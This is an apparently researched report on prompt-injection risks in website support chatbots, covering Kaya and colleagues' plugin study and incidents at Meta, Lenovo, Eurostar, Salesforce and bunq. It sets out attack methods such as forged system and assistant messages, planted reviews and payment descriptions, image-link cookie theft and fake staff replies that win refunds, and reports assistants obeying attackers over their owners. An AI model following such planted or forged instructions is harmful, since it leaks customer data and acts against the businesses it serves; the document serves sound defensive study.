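The kitchenware shop is invented, but Kaya and colleagues measured how closely real websites resemble it. Their study, published at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, covers 17 chatbot plugins and more than 10,000 websites that use them. It reports how often owners copy their prompts, how many plugins accept a conversation history that the visitor can alter, and how many give customers' reviews the same priority as the owner's instructions. The paper numbers the plugins P1 to P17 instead of naming them.

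### How the team found the websites

The project began in the summer of 2024 with a group of student interns. Their poster in *Wild Chatbots*, by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, describes a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for sites that contain a known plugin's code. The search covered 7.8 million host names and found 3,094 sites with code from 20 plugins. The full study found 10,417 sites in the August 2024 archive and 17,474 in the April 2025 archive.

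A site can contain a plugin's code without having a working assistant, so the headline counts overstate the number of assistants that a customer or an attacker could talk to. The researchers put chatbots through four checks. The pass rate was 76 per cent for P1, the most common plugin, 53 per cent for P2 and 96 per cent for P4. These three plugins account for about 70 per cent of the sites. The researchers also examined 37 sites that had passed three checks and failed the last. The most common cause, in 13 cases, was that the site's OpenAI account had run out of quota.

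The sites with chatbots include those of local governments, universities, charities and international airports. About 1,100 are online shops. Almost 35 per cent of all the sites have domain names more than ten years old, which means many established organisations have added an assistant to an existing website.

### Most owners copied their prompts

The researchers collected prompts from live sites by exploiting a flaw in P1 that let them insert a forged message into the conversation. They tested 300 randomly chosen sites with P1 chatbots. Asking the assistant directly for its system prompt worked on 1 per cent of them. A forged message that presented the request as maintenance work succeeded on 56 per cent when labelled as a system message and on 55 per cent when labelled as an assistant message. The two versions worked on partly different sites, and together they recovered prompts from 219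 sites, or 73 per cent.

The team then compared these prompts with the templates that P1's developer offers in its documentation and dashboard. Of the 219 prompts, 76 per cent contained over 80 per cent of a known template, and 31 per cent were exact copies. The first figure comes from a lenient measure, the share of the shorter text's fragments that also appear in the longer one, so a long prompt with a short template pasted into it would count towards the 76 per cent.

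The researchers could not check the recovered prompts against the originals, and a model asked for its instructions may paraphrase or invent them. The exact copies are probably accurate, because a model is unlikely to reproduce a published template by chance. A more serious problem is that the 81 sites that revealed nothing may have had stricter or more original prompts. If so, copying is less common among P1's users than 76 per cent suggests. The study has no comparable figure for the other 16 plugins.

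Four templates account for the copying:

- The most popular, with 36 per cent, has about 50 words. It gives the assistant a name, tells it to answer only from the supplied information, and sets a fixed reply for when the answer isn't there. It also tells the assistant to refuse other questions and stay in character.
- The next, with 33 per cent, describes a friendly helper and adds four rules. The assistant must not mention its training data, let users divert it, go beyond that data, or do unrelated tasks.
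- A version of the first template in which the assistant plays a document instead of a support agent has 27 per cent.
- The last, with 4 per cent, resembles the second but warns that users may try to trick the assistant into unrelated tasks.

These templates mostly cover how the assistant should behave and which subjects it should discuss. None covers tools, such as when to use one or what values to give it. Two mention users who try to distract or trick the assistant, but none warns that the supplied information may itself contain hostile instructions. All four tell the model to rely on that information, which on many shops' sites includes customer reviews. These omissions hardly matter if the assistant only answers questions about opening hours, but they are serious if it can issue refunds.

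Website owners usually changed little in the prompts. Most edits gave the assistant a name, added facts about the business, adjusted the tone or told the assistant to ask for the visitor's contact details. About 5 per cent of the prompts asked for personal details, which then went to both the plugin company and the model's provider. Kaya and colleagues point out that owners could breach data protection law this way without realising it.

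Large software companies write their prompts very differently from small websites. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, analysed 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked. About 58 per cent of the words concerned tools and procedures, and tools were the most common subject of rules marked as strict. The word shares are approximate, because they come from a simple classifier that was right on 35 of 48 sample passages. Word-for-word copying between vendors was confined to a few pairs. In the closest pair, 54 per cent of the five-word sequences in the prompt for RooCode, a coding assistant and open-source offshoot of Cline, also appeared in Cline's prompt. The templates that small websites copy don't cover tools and procedures, the subject these vendors write about most.

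Developers also keep duplicate prompts in their own collections. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (2025) found them in 22 of the 92 repositories it examined, though prompts in a repository may not be in use.

Kaya and colleagues show that owners readily deploy prompts they did not write, but they do not show that those prompts are poisoned. Even so, an attacker who reads the four templates knows roughly what instructions most of P1's assistants run on, and a gap in one template appears on every site that uses it. P1's developer replaced the templates with stricter ones after hearing from the researchers. That helps new customers, but owners who pasted the old text into their settings may still be using it.

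### How a visitor can forge the conversation

The flaw that the researchers used to collect the prompts concerns the conversation history. Fourteen of the 17 plugins send the customer's messages from the browser as ordinary web requests. In eight of those, used by about 8,000 sites in August 2024, each request contains the entire conversation so far. The attack works as follows:

1. The visitor's browser sends the plugin's server every earlier message, each with its role, along with the new one.
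2. An attacker changes the request before it leaves his own computer. He can rewrite one of the assistant's replies or add a message that nobody sent.
3. The server accepts the history without checking it against any record, combines it with the system prompt and sends everything to the model.
4. The model receives the forged message under whatever role the attacker chose.

Seven of the eight plugins accept forged system and assistant messages, and the other, P7, accepts only forged assistant messages. The attacker does not have to imitate a role marker in his text, because the provider's software adds a real one. At the kitchenware shop, he could insert a system message with a new refund rule, or an assistant message in which the shop appears to have promised him 50 pounds.

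The forgery undermines the instruction hierarchy because that training prepares a model for users who try to override the system message from the user role, not for a hostile instruction in the system role. Changing a single role label creates what Kaya and colleagues describe as a distribution shift, meaning that the model meets a situation unlike its training examples.

An owner would have trouble noticing such an attack. In all eight plugins, the administrator's dashboard left out forged system messages and showed the original opening message even if the attacker had altered it.

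Engineers can fix this vulnerability completely without changing the model. The plugin can store the conversation on its own server and accept only the new message from the browser. Alternatively, it can digitally sign each genuine message with a secret key that stays on the server, and reject any history with a missing or incorrect signature. Either method guarantees that the roles are accurate, but a customer can still write a hostile message under the user role.

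### Reviews under the system role

Fifteen of the plugins can collect text from the owner's website automatically, and all 15 picked up third-party text from the researchers' test pages. The plugins insert this text under different roles. The team could read the role in OpenAI's request logs for WordPress plugins. For most others, they asked the chatbot and took the majority answer over five products, which is less certain.

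| Role given to text from the website | Plugins | Sites using them, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | 7 | about 12,900 |
| Assistant | 4 | about 2,800 |
| User | 3 | about 1,100 |
| Tool | 1 | about 560 |

The site counts are sums of the plugins' individual totals, and not every owner turns on automatic collection. Even so, a typical site in the study runs a plugin that would give a stranger's review the same priority as the developer's own instructions. Providers designed the tool role for such outside material, but only one plugin uses it. Most of the plugins don't record retrieved passages in the owner's dashboard, so an owner who sees a strange reply can't trace it to a review.

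The researchers randomly chose 100 online shops with P1 chatbots to test whether reviews reach live assistants. Forty-one let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The team asked the 36 assistants questions such as why a named customer had complained about a product. Thirteen replied with details from the reviews.

The sample was 100 shops, so the true share among P1's online shops could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 21 per cent. The method also misses some cases, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers. The team did not test guest posts, social media feeds or support threads, which can also carry strangers' text to an assistant.

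The team planted nothing on these sites, so the 13 shops were open to attack but had not necessarily been attacked. In the interns' poster, Landerer and colleagues report "one example of poisoning" and two sites at risk among 28 randomly chosen sites whose plugins collect web pages, but they give no details of the poisoned site.

### Testing forged messages on 11 models

The researchers measured the effect of these flaws on a simulated shop instead of attacking real ones. They took 35 product pages from the water bottle company Nalgene's website and built an assistant with the same main parts as the plugins. They tested it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ran each setting ten times.

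The assistant had one of three system prompts. The "insecure" prompt, modelled on the most popular template, described a positive sales agent and set no strict limits on unrelated tasks. The "hardened" prompt, modelled on the second template, forbade tasks outside the assistant's role and data. The "hardened-specific" prompt also specifically banned programming.

The attacks had three goals. In prompt extraction, the attacker tried to make the assistant reveal its system prompt. In task hijacking, he tried to get free work from a chatbot that the shop pays for, in this case a short program. In tool hijacking, he targeted a tool that messages a staff channel when a customer mentions a certain topic. He tried to make the assistant use it to post a web address of his choice to a channel that the whole company reads, as someone might do to lure employees to a fraudulent site.

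The attack texts mostly announced that the assistant's role or tool instructions had changed. ChatGPT helped to write five versions for each goal, and the researchers kept the one that did best in trials on some of the models. They tested it as a forged system message, a forged assistant message and an ordinary user message. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

| Goal | System prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | User message |
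|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt extraction | Insecure | 54 | 41 | 28 |
| | Hardened | 60 | 38 | 0 |
| | Hardened-specific | 60 | 42 | 1 |
| Task hijacking | Insecure | 98 | 59 | 10 |
| | Hardened | 62 | 38 | 0 |
| | Hardened-specific | 24 | 15 | 0 |
| Tool hijacking | Insecure | 30 | 48 | 37 |
| | Hardened | 40 | 67 | 38 |
| | Hardened-specific | 60 | 71 | 37 |

Only OpenAI's five models accept system messages mid-conversation, so the column for forged system messages covers only them. The other two columns cover all 11 models, which makes small differences between columns unreliable.

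With a hardened prompt, ordinary user messages almost never succeeded at prompt extraction or task hijacking, but forged messages often did. An owner who chose a good template and a well-trained model could lose most of the benefit by using a plugin that trusts the browser.

### Why stricter prompts did not protect the tools

Naming the forbidden activity in the system prompt helped against task hijacking. With forged system messages, the success rate fell from 98 per cent under the insecure prompt to 24 per cent under the one that banned programming. For tool hijacking, stricter prompts made no difference to the success rate of attacks sent as user messages, and attacks using forged messages succeeded more often.

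The reason seems to be that only one of the attacks involves a task outside the sales agent's job. A rule against unrelated tasks gives the model grounds to refuse to write a program. Sending a notification is part of the job, and the attacker changes only the channel and topic, which no rule in the hardened prompt mentions. P1 keeps the instructions for each tool in a separate block after the rest of the system prompt, and Kaya and colleagues conclude that strengthening one part does little to protect the other.

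Similarly, a rule that the kitchenware shop's assistant must discuss only pans and casserole dishes would not stop it from emailing a customer's order details to a stranger, because answering questions about orders is its job.

The paper does not fully explain why stricter prompts sometimes made tool hijacking easier. The change occurred mainly in a few models. Against GPT-4o, forged system messages never worked with the insecure prompt but worked in all ten runs with each of the other two prompts. A prompt with firm rules might make a model follow all its instructions more strictly, including a forged rule about a tool. With only ten runs of a single attack text, the result could also be a quirk of the wording.

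Success rates varied widely between models. Attempts to hijack an assistant's tools through an ordinary user message succeeded in all 90 runs on Google's three Gemini models and all 30 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in only 2 of 150 runs on OpenAI's models. The average was about 37 per cent, but hardly any assistant had a rate close to that. Larger models were not always safer, since OpenAI's small "mini" models resisted some attacks better than their larger counterparts.

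All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models resist ordinary injection better. The effect of a forged role is less likely to disappear, because models are trained to give system messages priority. The researchers fixed the attack texts before testing began, so these rates may understate what a persistent attacker could achieve against the same models.

### What a planted review did

To test indirect injection, the researchers imagined a competitor who posts a comment on a product page. The competitor names the product, so that a search for it will probably retrieve the comment, and instructs the assistant to look up a rival brand of bottle. A customer later asks about the product. The attack counted as successful if the assistant searched the web for the rival and included links from the results in its answer.

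The team varied where the retrieved page text went. Some plugins, including P2 and probably P1, add it to the end of the system prompt. Others put it in a message of its own. The researchers also tried wrapping the text in tags that label it as data. The table shows average success rates in per cent:

| Place of the retrieved text | Insecure prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened-specific prompt | Hardened prompt, text in tags |
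|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the system prompt | 41 | 35 | 32 | 30 |
| Separate system message (OpenAI only) | 38 | 24 | 24 | 2 |
| Assistant message | 15 | 10 | 15 | 21 |
| User message | 31 | 38 | 35 | 31 |
| Tool result | 13 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

The tool role was the safest place for the planted comment. Gros and Gleave found that their judging models were easier to fool through tool results, but the type of text may explain the difference. Many of their successful texts stated a false fact, while the planted comment gave an order. Models may have learned to ignore orders in tool results but still accept the facts reported there. If so, the tool role would protect the kitchenware shop better against a review that demands a refund than against one that misstates its refund policy.

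Adding the text to the end of the system prompt was most dangerous with some of the more capable models. With the insecure prompt, the attack worked in all ten runs on o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in nine of ten on Claude Sonnet 4. It never worked on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers think more capable models are better at following any instructions in the system prompt. An owner who keeps such a plugin and upgrades her model could therefore make her assistant easier to attack through reviews.

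Even with a hardened prompt and the text in the tool role, between 5 and 10 per cent of attacks succeeded. The tool role's lower rank makes the model less likely to obey the comment, but it still can. The hardened prompt restricts the assistant to its subject, but a search for another water bottle is not obviously off the subject. The search tool also still had P1's default instructions.

The remaining successes also came from only a few models. With plain text and the hardened prompt, attacks succeeded in seven of 110 runs, three on GPT-4.1 mini, three on Gemini 2.5 Pro and one on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With tags, all ten successes came from the two Gemini models, seven of them from Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded on the other eight models in either test, but a shop using Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been far more exposed than the average suggests.

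Ten failed runs do not prove that an attack cannot work, especially when all ten use the same text. In a smaller experiment, the researchers tried other styles of attack. Direct orders in a planted comment were sometimes about four times as effective as the announcements of a new role used in the main tests. Telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions was the least effective, probably because providers train models to resist that familiar wording.

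In April 2025, few assistants had tools for an attacker to misuse. P1 had introduced tools that February, and the researchers found 144 of its chatbots with at least one switched on, out of about 7,600 sites. Forty-three had web search, 40 could show a booking calendar and ten could send notifications. Another 42 had tools that the site's own developers had built, and leaked descriptions suggest that some of these could look up orders, recover passwords or write emails. Kaya and colleagues did not test the custom tools because doing so could have disrupted real businesses. They expect them to be at least as vulnerable as the ready-made ones, which is plausible but unproven.

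### Two inexpensive repairs

Stronger defences exist, but the researchers doubt that plugin companies would accept the cost and engineering work. They propose two cheaper measures that a plugin could adopt without replacing its model.

UGCBuster separates what customers wrote from what the shop wrote before any of it reaches the assistant. Web pages usually keep reviews in their own part of the HTML structure, so UGCBuster groups a page's text by its position in that structure. It then asks a language model to look for signs of customers' writing, such as usernames, dates, or questions with answers, and marks the whole section that contains them. The plugin's developer can leave these sections out, review them by hand, or apply stricter formatting to them.

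The researchers tested UGCBuster on three pages from each of ten real online shops. It found the right sections every time, with one false alarm, and cost about five US cents a page. For the kitchenware shop, leaving out reviews would remove the planted review, but the assistant could no longer tell customers what other buyers think of a pan. UGCBuster uses a language model to read the reviews, and the tests did not include reviews written to fool the model.

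The other repair is to rewrite the instructions for each tool. A language model adds general rules, such as ignoring any text that asks for the tool or tries to change its values. It also adds rules specific to that tool. For the notification tool, the new instructions allowed only the channel and topics that the owner had set. When the team repeated the experiments with these instructions, attack success rates fell by 40 to 75 per cent.

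This is a useful gain from adding a few sentences. A reduction of that size would still leave the 37 per cent rate for tool hijacking by ordinary user message at between 9 and 22 per cent. The conference's reviewers also noted that it was unclear how well either defence would work against attackers who adapt to it. The model may not follow an instruction about channels, but if the software accepted only one channel, the attacker would have nothing to change.

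### How the plugin companies responded

The researchers reported the forged-history flaw to all eight affected plugin companies in October 2024, and four replied within three days. P1 moved the conversation history to its own server and had adopted stricter prompts by December. The new prompts ban programming, probably because customers had complained that people were using their chatbots for it. P2 said some of its features depend on being able to edit messages, so "it's a delicate balance to address this issue". It now records a warning when someone forges a message but still accepts it.

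The other six did not reply or had not fixed the flaw when the paper appeared. Together with P2, they ran on about 5,700 sites in April 2025. Kaya and colleagues write that P2 and P7 each had more than ten entries for ordinary web flaws in public databases, so security researchers had examined both closely. This basic error still went unnoticed for nearly two years.

The team also found plugins that leaked information directly. Four showed the owner's system prompt in plain text to anyone who inspected the web traffic, though P7's developer quickly fixed this. P12 sent the owner's OpenAI key to each visitor's browser, so a stranger could have run up charges on the account. Its developer had only partly fixed the problem, even after a second warning.

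The risk from customer reviews got the weakest response. The researchers reported it to P1 and P2, whose plugins ran on about 11,000 of the 17,474 sites in April 2025, but neither company had done anything about it. Every request in such an attack is genuine, so checking the conversation history would not catch it. To prevent this, both plugins would have to put retrieved text under a different role or leave out what customers wrote. Until they do, shop owners have to decide whether to collect reviews, and they may not know that their plugin is doing it.

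## What has happened to support assistants in use

Kaya and colleagues tried most of their attacks on a simulated shop. Evidence about live assistants comes mainly from security companies, which test a system, tell its owner about any flaws and publish their findings once they are fixed. Customers seldom lose anything in these tests. The major exception was in spring 2026, when thieves used Meta's support assistant to take over Instagram accounts.

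News reports tend to call all of these cases prompt injection, but three different failures lie behind them. Each could happen at the kitchenware shop:

- The model obeys the wrong text: the assistant reads a planted review and emails a customer's order details to the reviewer.
- The software trusts the model's output: the chat window treats the model's reply as part of the web page, so any code in the reply runs.
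- An access check is missing: the order tool returns an order to anyone who types its number, whoever placed it.

To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the harm would still have happened with a model that never obeyed a stranger's instructions.

### How thieves took over Instagram accounts

In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant because Instagram users who lost access to their accounts had no human support. One part of the system, High Touch Support, could send password reset links. On 1 June, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported hackers' claims that they had used the assistant to break into well-known accounts. The weekend before, outsiders had taken over the accounts of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and a senior official of the US Space Force.

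Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method that pro-Iran hackers posted on the messaging service Telegram:

1. The attacker connects to Instagram through a server near the account owner's home town and starts a password reset.
2. He opens a chat with the assistant and asks it to link the account to a new email address, which is his own.
3. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address, and the code lets him choose a new password.

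The hackers said the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. They also claimed to have taken short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

Meta reported 20,225 affected people to the state of Maine, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, treats that number as a minimum, but according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*, Meta calls it an upper bound because some of the requests may have come from the accounts' real owners. The upper bound is more likely, since Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to the state of Nebraska also describes the accounts there as "potentially" compromised. The Maine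 filing dates the incident to 17 April, and Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May, so the thieves may have had more than six weeks to exploit it.

The cause is also in dispute. A Reuters story in Khaleej Times, *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), cites experts who classed the attack as prompt injection. Meta disagreed in its breach notice, which is quoted in Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). Meta wrote that the tool "functioned as intended", but that a bug in separate code kept the system from checking whether the address a person gave matched the one on the account. As a result, the system sent the reset link to an unknown address instead of rejecting it.

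If Meta's explanation is right, the attack seems to have succeeded because an identity check was missing, and it did not depend on prompt injection. People who have lost their old mailbox also ask a recovery assistant to use a new address, so the request contained no hostile instruction for the model to detect. A model that resisted every injection would still have passed the request on, but a working identity check would have stopped the link even if the model was easy to manipulate.

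Meta had a reason to blame an ordinary bug rather than its AI, and no outsider has published an examination of the code. But the hackers' video supports Meta's explanation, since it shows them asking for the new address without any elaborate trick. The Reuters story does not mention the breach notice, so the experts may not have known about the bug when they spoke. One of them, Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift, described the failure much as Meta did, as a model with "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

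Meta disabled the assistant, cancelled the reset links it had sent and made affected users prove their identity again. It promised to repair the check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that takeovers continued for a day after Meta declared the problem solved, so the first repair may have been incomplete. The intruders could have read private messages and contact details, but Meta says it has no evidence of what, if anything, they viewed.

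The kitchenware shop has the same gap on a smaller scale, because nothing in its set-up checks that the person in the chat placed the order. A customer who mistypes one digit could receive a stranger's address.

### Replies that ran as code

A model's reply can contain code that runs in the chat window, just as an unescaped review can contain code that runs on a product page. Web programmers call this attack cross-site scripting, or XSS.

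*Lenovo's Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information* (Fisher, 2025) describes how researchers from the news site Cybernews used prompt injection against Lenovo's assistant, Lena, in 2025. They needed only one message of about 400 characters. It opened with an ordinary question about a laptop and asked for the answer in several formats, including HTML. It also told Lena to include an image with a broken address and insisted that the customer needed to see it. When the image failed to load, the browser followed an instruction attached to it and sent its session cookies to the researchers' server.

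A session cookie is a small piece of data that keeps a person logged in to a website, so anyone with a copy can get in without a password. The researchers obtained cookies belonging to Lenovo's support staff, so Lena's reply must have run in employees' browsers as well as the researchers' own. A criminal with such a cookie could have read live chats and perhaps past conversations. Cybernews' *Lenovo "Lena" AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) adds that the flaw could have been a way into other parts of the company's network. Fisher reports no sign that anyone did either. Lenovo confirmed the flaw and secured its systems.

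Lena followed the researchers' instructions, but it is hard to say that it shouldn't have, since a customer may reasonably ask for a picture of a laptop or an answer in a particular format. The main failure was in the software that displayed the reply. Better training against injection might have led the model to refuse, but escaping the reply would have made the code harmless every time.

In *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, Willing (2025) reports that Ross Donald of the security company Pen Test Partners found the same weakness in the chatbot on Eurostar's website. Donald also found a version of the forged-history flaw that Kaya and colleagues found in website plugins. As with those plugins, the visitor's browser sent the whole conversation with each new message. Messages that had passed Eurostar's content filter could carry a digital signature, a repair that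 Kaya and colleagues recommend. But the server checked only the latest message's signature, so Donald could send a harmless message that passed the filter and rewrite any earlier one.

Donald used the altered history to get the model to reveal its name and system prompt, and then to return HTML of his choice, which the chat window displayed without sanitizing it. The server also accepted made-up conversation and message IDs. Donald thought an attacker could combine these flaws to make code appear in another customer's chat, but he did not test the full attack.

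No other customer's data came out, and the chatbot had only limited functions at the time. Eurostar says customer data was never at risk, according to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*. A critique on a personal website, mldangelo.pages.dev, objects that the report shows no concrete harm, because Donald reached nobody else's data and caused no action that he was not entitled to. This is a fair judgement of severity, since code that runs only in the attacker's own browser harms nobody, and a leaked system prompt is at most an embarrassment if it contains no secrets. It is a weaker argument against repairing the flaws, because a company that later connects the chatbot to bookings would expose its customers even if the faulty code stayed the same.

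Eurostar handled the report badly. Donald submitted it in June 2025 and heard nothing for weeks. When a colleague followed up through LinkedIn, Eurostar found no record of it. The company had since outsourced its reporting programme. At one point Eurostar suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. Pen Test Partners confirmed the repairs before publishing, though Donald wrote that he did not know whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

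Willing also mentions that a Yellow.ai chatbot had a flaw like Lenovo's. Researchers got the chatbot to write HTML and JavaScript that could have stolen session cookies. The company has since patched the flaw.

### Hostile text in customer records

In the Lenovo and Eurostar tests, the attacker talked directly to the assistant. Two other cases involved indirect injection through text already in the company's records.

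The first concerns Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with a company's customer records. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma Security, which also discovered AgentSmith, found the flaw and reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. Noma called it ForcedLeak, and its severity score was 9.4 out of 10. It affected companies that used Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns entries in a website's contact form into sales records.

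Anyone on the internet could fill in such a form. The hostile text went into the description field, which accepts very long entries, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). Nothing happened until an employee later used Agentforce for routine work, according to Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025). The agent then read the record and followed the instructions in it.

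The attacker also needed a way to get the data out. Salesforce used a list of approved outside addresses to restrict where the browser could send data from a page, but one of the approved domains had expired. An attacker could have bought it and received customer data at an address the browser allowed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce regained control of the domain and began to enforce its list of trusted addresses. A spokesperson quoted by Salesforce Ben said the patches stop Agentforce from sending output to untrusted addresses.

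These repairs block the route by which data left Salesforce, but they do not stop the model from following instructions in a contact form. They presumably would not stop an instruction whose effect stays inside Salesforce. ForcedLeak also differs slightly from a support chat because an employee was using the agent. But the kitchenware shop's assistant reads delivery notes that customers type at checkout, and those reach the model much as the contact form text did.

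The other case involves bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, whose app includes an assistant that answers questions about a customer's account. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test by their security company, Blue41. The tester sent 0.02 euros to the target's account and wrote instructions into the transfer's description. When the target asked the assistant for an overview of recent transactions, the software fetched the records and passed them, including the description, to the model. The assistant then showed a phishing message that posed as a request from the bank to log in again.

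A planted review reaches the assistant only when a search retrieves it, but a transfer goes straight into a chosen person's records, and the assistant reads it when that person asks about recent payments. The resulting message appears in the bank's app and can mention real transactions, which makes it far more convincing than a phishing email. The attack took a two-cent transfer and didn't require the assistant to be able to move money.

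Bunq already had filters for prompt injection. Blue41's first, crude text triggered them, but a more careful version resembled ordinary transaction data and got through. The text became dangerous only when the model read it while producing an answer, so a filter that examined only the transaction description had little to detect.

The harm occurred only in a controlled demonstration, and Blue41 does not report that anyone used the flaw against a real customer. Its account is a case study on its own website about work for a client, so it has reason to emphasize both the danger and the success of the repair. Blue41 and bunq discussed limiting which transaction fields the model receives, separating data from instructions, restricting links in replies and monitoring the assistant's behaviour. They then checked together that the measures bunq adopted had fixed the flaw.

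### What a bug hunter found in a few weekends

At the DEF CON 34 security conference in 2026, Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty platform Intigriti, presented flaws he had found in support agents at several companies. A bug bounty is a payment from a company to an outsider who reports a flaw. De Ceukelaire earned more than 50,000 dollars from this work in a few weekends, according to *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026).

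Many of the flaws involve assistants that answer email. Sender addresses are easy to forge, and some assistants relied on an unverified address to decide whose account to open. In some instances, an attacker could ask a question in the victim's name and receive a copy of the answer. In another case, De Ceukelaire got a company's assistant to send a customer a phishing message from the company's real support address.

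Other weaknesses were in the checks meant to prevent this. One assistant asked for a code from the customer's inbox and allowed only a few guesses, but its software could mistake another spelling of the same email address for a new customer and allow more. Companies may also run a telephone line that gives access to the same accounts with a weaker check. In one system, the assistant took the address exactly as the customer typed it and put it in a request to the company's database service, which misread it and returned someone else's profile. Programmers knew about all of these mistakes before language models existed, and they could make them in a support system without one.

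Some findings depend on the model confusing who wrote what. An attacker could write an email that included a fake earlier reply from the company's staff, which the support software displayed as a real message. In the example, the agent took the reply for an approval, leading to a $4,200 refund. The attack resembles the forged history in the plugins, but requires only ordinary quoted text in an email.

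Some assistants also collect pages from the company's own website and treat everything on them as official, including visitors' comments. De Ceukelaire added a forum comment about a discount code that did not exist, and an assistant later cited it to customers as a fact from the knowledge base. This happened in a live assistant and resembles the risk from reviews that Kaya and colleagues measured. A model trained to ignore orders in retrieved text would still repeat the comment, because it contained a false statement and no order.

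Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also warn against relying on staff to catch such attacks. An email can show a person one text and give the model another, so the employee who approves the agent's draft may never see the instruction behind it.

Most of the companies in the article are unnamed, and some of the examples look like illustrations of a technique rather than records of a particular attack. Intigriti also makes its money from bug bounties. The payments are better evidence, since companies seldom pay for flaws they consider imaginary, but the payments do not show how common each flaw is. Fisher cites Zenity's finding that 3,500 public-facing agents were open to injection attacks like the one on Lena. Zenity is itself a security company, and nobody knows how many of those agents criminals have tried to attack.

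### Pranks, mistakes and fabricated screenshots

Some well-known stories about support assistants involve no security breach. Fisher recalls that the delivery company DPD's chatbot swore when a customer prompted it to, and wrote a poem about how bad the company was. The Reuters story mentions a Chevrolet dealership whose bot agreed to sell a large SUV for one dollar. In both cases a customer got the model to follow his instructions over its owner's, so these are direct injections in the broad sense, but the bots only produced text. The same replies would matter much more from an assistant that could take payment and complete a sale.

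Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice, and judges ruled that the airline had to honour it. New York City's assistant for small businesses suggested illegal actions in 2024. Both were model errors rather than attacks, so a filter for hostile text would not have prevented them.

Press reports in 2026 described viral screenshots of the McDonald's and Chipotle assistants as fabricated, but treated the bypasses of Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, as real. Chat screenshots are weak evidence because anyone can edit the text on a web page before capturing it, and even a genuine reply may be impossible to reproduce the next day. The Instagram story also began with a video and screenshots from anonymous accounts, but Meta later acknowledged the problem and filed legal notices giving a date, a number and a cause. Lenovo and Salesforce also confirmed the flaws in their products.

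### The cases sorted by cause

The table separates the harm that someone demonstrated from the harm that the reports describe as possible.

| Case | Main cause | What else went wrong | Demonstrated | Only possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, 2026 | Missing identity check | | Thieves took over accounts, up to 20,225 by Meta's count | Reading of private messages |
| Lenovo's Lena, 2025 | Software trusted the output | Model followed a customer's odd request | Researchers obtained staff session cookies | Entry to the support system |
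| Eurostar, 2025 | Server accepted an altered history | Page displayed the model's HTML uncleaned | Leak of the system prompt, code in the tester's own window | Code in other customers' chats |
| Agentforce, 2025 | Model obeyed a form entry | Approved list included an expired domain | No theft by criminals reported | Theft of customer records |
| bunq, 2026 | Model obeyed a payment description | Filters missed the text | Phishing message in a controlled test | Theft from customers |

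Eurostar fits the scheme least well. The chat history could be altered because the system didn't check where messages came from, but this mattered only because the model obeyed the forged message. The Agentforce theft likewise required both a model that followed instructions in the form and a page that let the data out, so fixing either would have prevented the leak.

Five cases are too few for percentages, and security companies choose what to test. Even so, the only case with thousands of victims did not depend on a model confusing instructions with data. Thieves use the easiest method, and asking for a password reset is easier than writing text that fools both a model and its filters. Cases like bunq's may become more attractive to criminals as companies close the simpler gaps.

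The companies also tended to make their repairs outside the model. Salesforce changed which addresses the output could reach, and Meta removed the faulty code and promised a working check. No report on these five cases mentions a company retraining its model or switching to a safer one, although the details of Lenovo's and Eurostar's repairs are not public.

### Has a copied prompt caused a breach?

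None of the accounts of these incidents gives an outside prompt as the cause. In the best-documented case, Meta's system would have sent reset links to strangers no matter who wrote the assistant's prompt. The failure of Lenovo's chat window probably did not depend on who wrote its prompt either. Prompt libraries do have flaws, but LangChain and Noma found no sign that anyone had exploited one of them, AgentSmith.

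This gives some reason to doubt that poisoned prompts have been a major route into the assistants of large companies, but it is much weaker evidence about small ones. Researchers test well-known brands, whose flaws earn bounties and press coverage. The owners who copy a template run websites like those in Kaya and colleagues' study, and a shop that loses money on a few improper refunds is unlikely to make the news or hire an investigator.

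An investigator would also have to ask where the prompt came from, which published accounts rarely cover. Donald extracted Eurostar's system prompt, but its wording alone would not show who wrote it. If a copied template had put a customer's message in an unsafe part of the prompt, the investigator would probably find the hostile message and record a prompt injection without mentioning the template, even if the same message would have failed against a better template.

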